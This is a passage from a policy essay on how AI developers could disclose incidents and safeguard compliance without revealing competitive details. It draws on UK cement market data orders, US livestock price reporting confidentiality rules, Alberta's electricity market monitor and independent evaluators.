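Delayed disclosure may protect AI developers especially well because they replace their models so quickly. Six-month-old technical details mostly describe a superseded model. But if a company finds a flaw in its training data in January and discloses it in July, competitors may have trained models with the same flaw in the meantime. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to publish the flaw and the test for it immediately, while letting them hold back capability scores.

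Waiting also slows the discovery of broken promises. In the earlier example of two developers racing for a large prize, a yearly audit was almost too slow for them to hold each other to their safeguards. A six-month delay would make this only slightly easier, lowering the critical discount factor from 0.98 to 0.97.

### Pooling the figures

In January 2014 the Competition Commission, which the CMA has since replaced, concluded that British cement producers were coordinating. According to CemNet's *UK regulator demands domestic shake up* (2014), the commission put the cost to consumers at around £50 million a year. Pearson's *Competition Commission promises hard-hitting action in the cement market*, a post on an economics teaching blog, explains that the commission did not accuse the producers of breaking the law, but thought the three main ones knew too much about each other and used letters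 announcing price rises to signal their plans.

The commission told two producers to sell assets. The CMA's *Aggregates, Cement And Ready-Mix Concrete Price Announcement Order 2016* (2016) then stopped suppliers from sending customers the same general price letter. A supplier can still tell each customer its own price, so buyers lost little.

The CMA's *Cement Market Data Order 2016* (2016) restricts the release of production and sales figures. A producer may not publish its own volumes for five years. A trade association can still receive industry totals, but an independent third party has to collect the figures, combine those of at least three producers and wait at least three months before handing over the total.

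Firms can still learn a good deal from a total that includes their own sales. Suppose four producers each sell 100,000 tonnes a quarter, and then one of them sells only 90,000. If the total has fallen to 360,000, demand is weak. If it is still 400,000, a rival has taken some of its customers. The total therefore helps firms distinguish cheating from weak demand, which is difficult for the firms in Green and Porter's model. It doesn't show which of the three rivals to punish, and the three-month wait delays any punishment.

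No published study seems to isolate the effect of these limits on cement prices. Doing so would be hard because the sale of a plant changed the market at around the same time.

Honest users may lose little when data are pooled. Overgaard and Møllgaard note that a firm can compare itself with the industry average using aggregate data alone. In Alberta, companies had argued that they needed the hourly report to predict prices. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2025), in *Wholesale Price Prediction*, found that it improved forecasts in some conditions, but that the gains had little economic significance. Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Role of Information Disclosure on Bidding Behavior*, could predict companies' bids well from market-wide figures, and details about individual firms added little. The economist Nils-Henrik von der Fehr similarly thought that Europe's disclosure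 rules for electricity required too much detail too quickly.

### When too few firms report

American meatpackers have to tell the government what they pay for cattle and pigs, so that farmers know the going rate. Suppose only two packers buy cattle one morning. One pays an average of $900 each for 600 cattle, and the government reports an average of $912 for all 1,000 sold. The first packer can subtract its own purchases to find that its rival paid an average of $930 each for 400. With three packers, it could work out only the average of the other two.

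According to the Agricultural Marketing Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting* (2001), the government at first published a figure only if at least three firms had supplied data and none accounted for 60% or more of the volume. Between April and mid-June 2001, this rule blocked 703 of 2,376 daily reports, leaving farmers without about 30% of them.

The agency then began applying its tests over the previous 60 days instead of to each report. At least three firms must report at least half the time, no firm may supply more than 70% of the data, and no firm may be the sole reporter more than 20% of the time. Under these rules, it would have withheld fewer than 2% of the same reports. Some reports now contain a single packer's purchases, but the agency keeps the number of firms secret, so competitors can't be sure which reports those are. According to the Agricultural Marketing Service's *3/70/20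 Confidentiality Guideline*, the agency also merges regions and publishes rolling averages, which hide local differences that farmers might want to see.

These figures show how much information each rule hides, but not whether packers would have paid farmers less if they had seen more of it. Some people in the industry still worry about confidentiality while others want more detail, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Livestock Mandatory Reporting Act*.

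The original livestock rule would work badly for AI incidents. If each of five developers had a 30% chance of reporting an incident in a given year, at least three would report in only about one year in six, and the government would publish nothing in the other years. The 60% limit would also block publication whenever one company was responsible for most of the incidents, which is when the public would most want to know.

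Publishing totals without such a rule would reveal more to competitors than to the public, because each developer can subtract its own figure, as with California's yearly incident counts.

| What a government publishes about five developers | What one developer can work out | What the public can work out |
|---|---|---|
| An average of 30 days' testing before release | If it tested for 50 days, its rivals averaged 25 | The industry average |
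| Four of the five kept to their safety frameworks | If it kept to its own, each rival has a 25% chance of being the one that didn't | Each developer has a 20% chance |

The second row is more worrying because a developer that kept its promises would learn that a rival had broken its own, but not which one. The developer would have an excuse to loosen its own safeguards, but it couldn't criticise the right company. Naming the rival would put the pressure on it instead.

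### Telling only the government

Alberta's market monitor has always been able to see who made each offer, and British cement producers can still report their volumes to the statistics office and other government bodies. Rivals learn nothing from this as long as officials keep the figures private. The monitor also gave Brown and colleagues confidential records of offers with the companies' names attached, which made the research on Alberta possible, including the study that uncovered TransCanada's pattern. Governments could let researchers study AI incident reports in the same way.

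The public then depends on officials, who may be slow to act on what they see. Alberta's monitor published its concerns about the hourly report in August 2013, companies contested its proposed remedy, and the report continued for almost four more years.

Confidential reporting has a further drawback when it covers safeguards, because it can hide evidence that would let rivals trust each other. Electricity customers gain if power companies know less about each other, but an AI developer that can't see its rivals' safeguards may assume the worst and cut its own. OpenAI's complaint about not knowing its rivals' standards suggests that this worry is real.

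If rivals can't see a lapse, only the government can punish it. In the earlier example, where winning was worth 1 and both teams took full precautions, the laggard could raise its expected gain from 0.5 to nearly 0.8 by cutting corners. If the government had a 25% chance of catching it, deterring it would take a penalty of about 1.2, more than the prize. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a small sum for the large developers it covers.

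### Evaluators and clearing houses

An independent evaluator could tell rivals whether a developer had kept its promises without showing them the evidence. The cement order sets useful conditions for this. The third party that collects the figures can't be a producer or have links to one, and it may never pass an individual producer's figures to anyone, even after the waiting period. Consultants who handle two producers' confidential data have to stop their staff from sharing it. An organisation with evaluators inside three AI companies could likewise use a separate team for each and make staff wait some months before switching teams.

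These barriers sometimes fail. The CMA found that the producers' trade association had accidentally received data from which someone could have estimated a producer's volumes, and had appointed a third party without first telling the regulator. In 2022 the producer Tarmac sent a trade association the output of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, at one of its sites. MLex's *Tarmac monitored by UK competition regulator over cement data disclosure* (2022) reports that the regulator took no enforcement action. The known breaches look like mistakes, but a similar mistake that revealed details of an AI developer's next training run could be much more useful to a competitor.

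A clearing house, which collects information from several companies and passes it on, can also serve AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. There seems to be no public account of how much they have shared. Under the cement order, a body like the Forum couldn't handle any single firm's recent figures, because its members fund and run it.

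That restriction would make more sense for training schedules or computing power than for attack methods or flaws in training data, which members need to know in detail to protect themselves. The Forum could handle shared hazards, while an independent evaluator handles evidence about whether each member kept its promises. The public learns nothing from a private exchange, so developers should still have to publish hazards once it is safe. Otherwise the clearing house could lead them to publish less.

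### Publishing the safeguard without the capability

Seemingly harmless information can reveal data that a rule is meant to keep confidential. The cement producer Hanson paid a trade association's subscription by mistake. The CMA ruled that the payment and its paperwork could have revealed Hanson's confidential volumes, presumably because the fee depended on them. According to Aggregates Business' *Hanson warned over cement market data breach*, the association's procedures kept the information from its board members, and so from other producers.

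A developer's safeguards may reveal its progress in the same way, since stricter safeguards suggest a more dangerous model. An evaluator could avoid this by certifying only that the developer's safeguards match whatever level its test results call for. Developers with weak models and those with dangerous ones would then receive the same certificate, so rivals would learn that a developer was keeping its promises but not how far ahead it was.

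The value of such a certificate depends on the evaluator. An evaluator that relies on the company for its income has a reason to be lenient, and one that wants to inform the public may reveal too much. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was useful both to people worried about the pace of AI and to Anthropic's competitors. The certificate also wouldn't show whether the company's thresholds were sensible. A developer that required strong safeguards only for extremely dangerous models could pass every year. The thresholds should therefore stay public, as they are under SB 53, since they reveal little about any particular model.

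Hiding what models can do has a drawback, because hospitals, banks and governments need to know what attackers may soon be able to do. Publishing the scores of a model already on sale tells rivals little. Disclosure is harder when a model that nobody outside the company can use has a dangerous ability. A government could warn the public about the ability without naming the developer. But every other developer would also learn from the warning that the ability was achievable, and the drug trials suggest that companies invest more when a similar approach succeeds.
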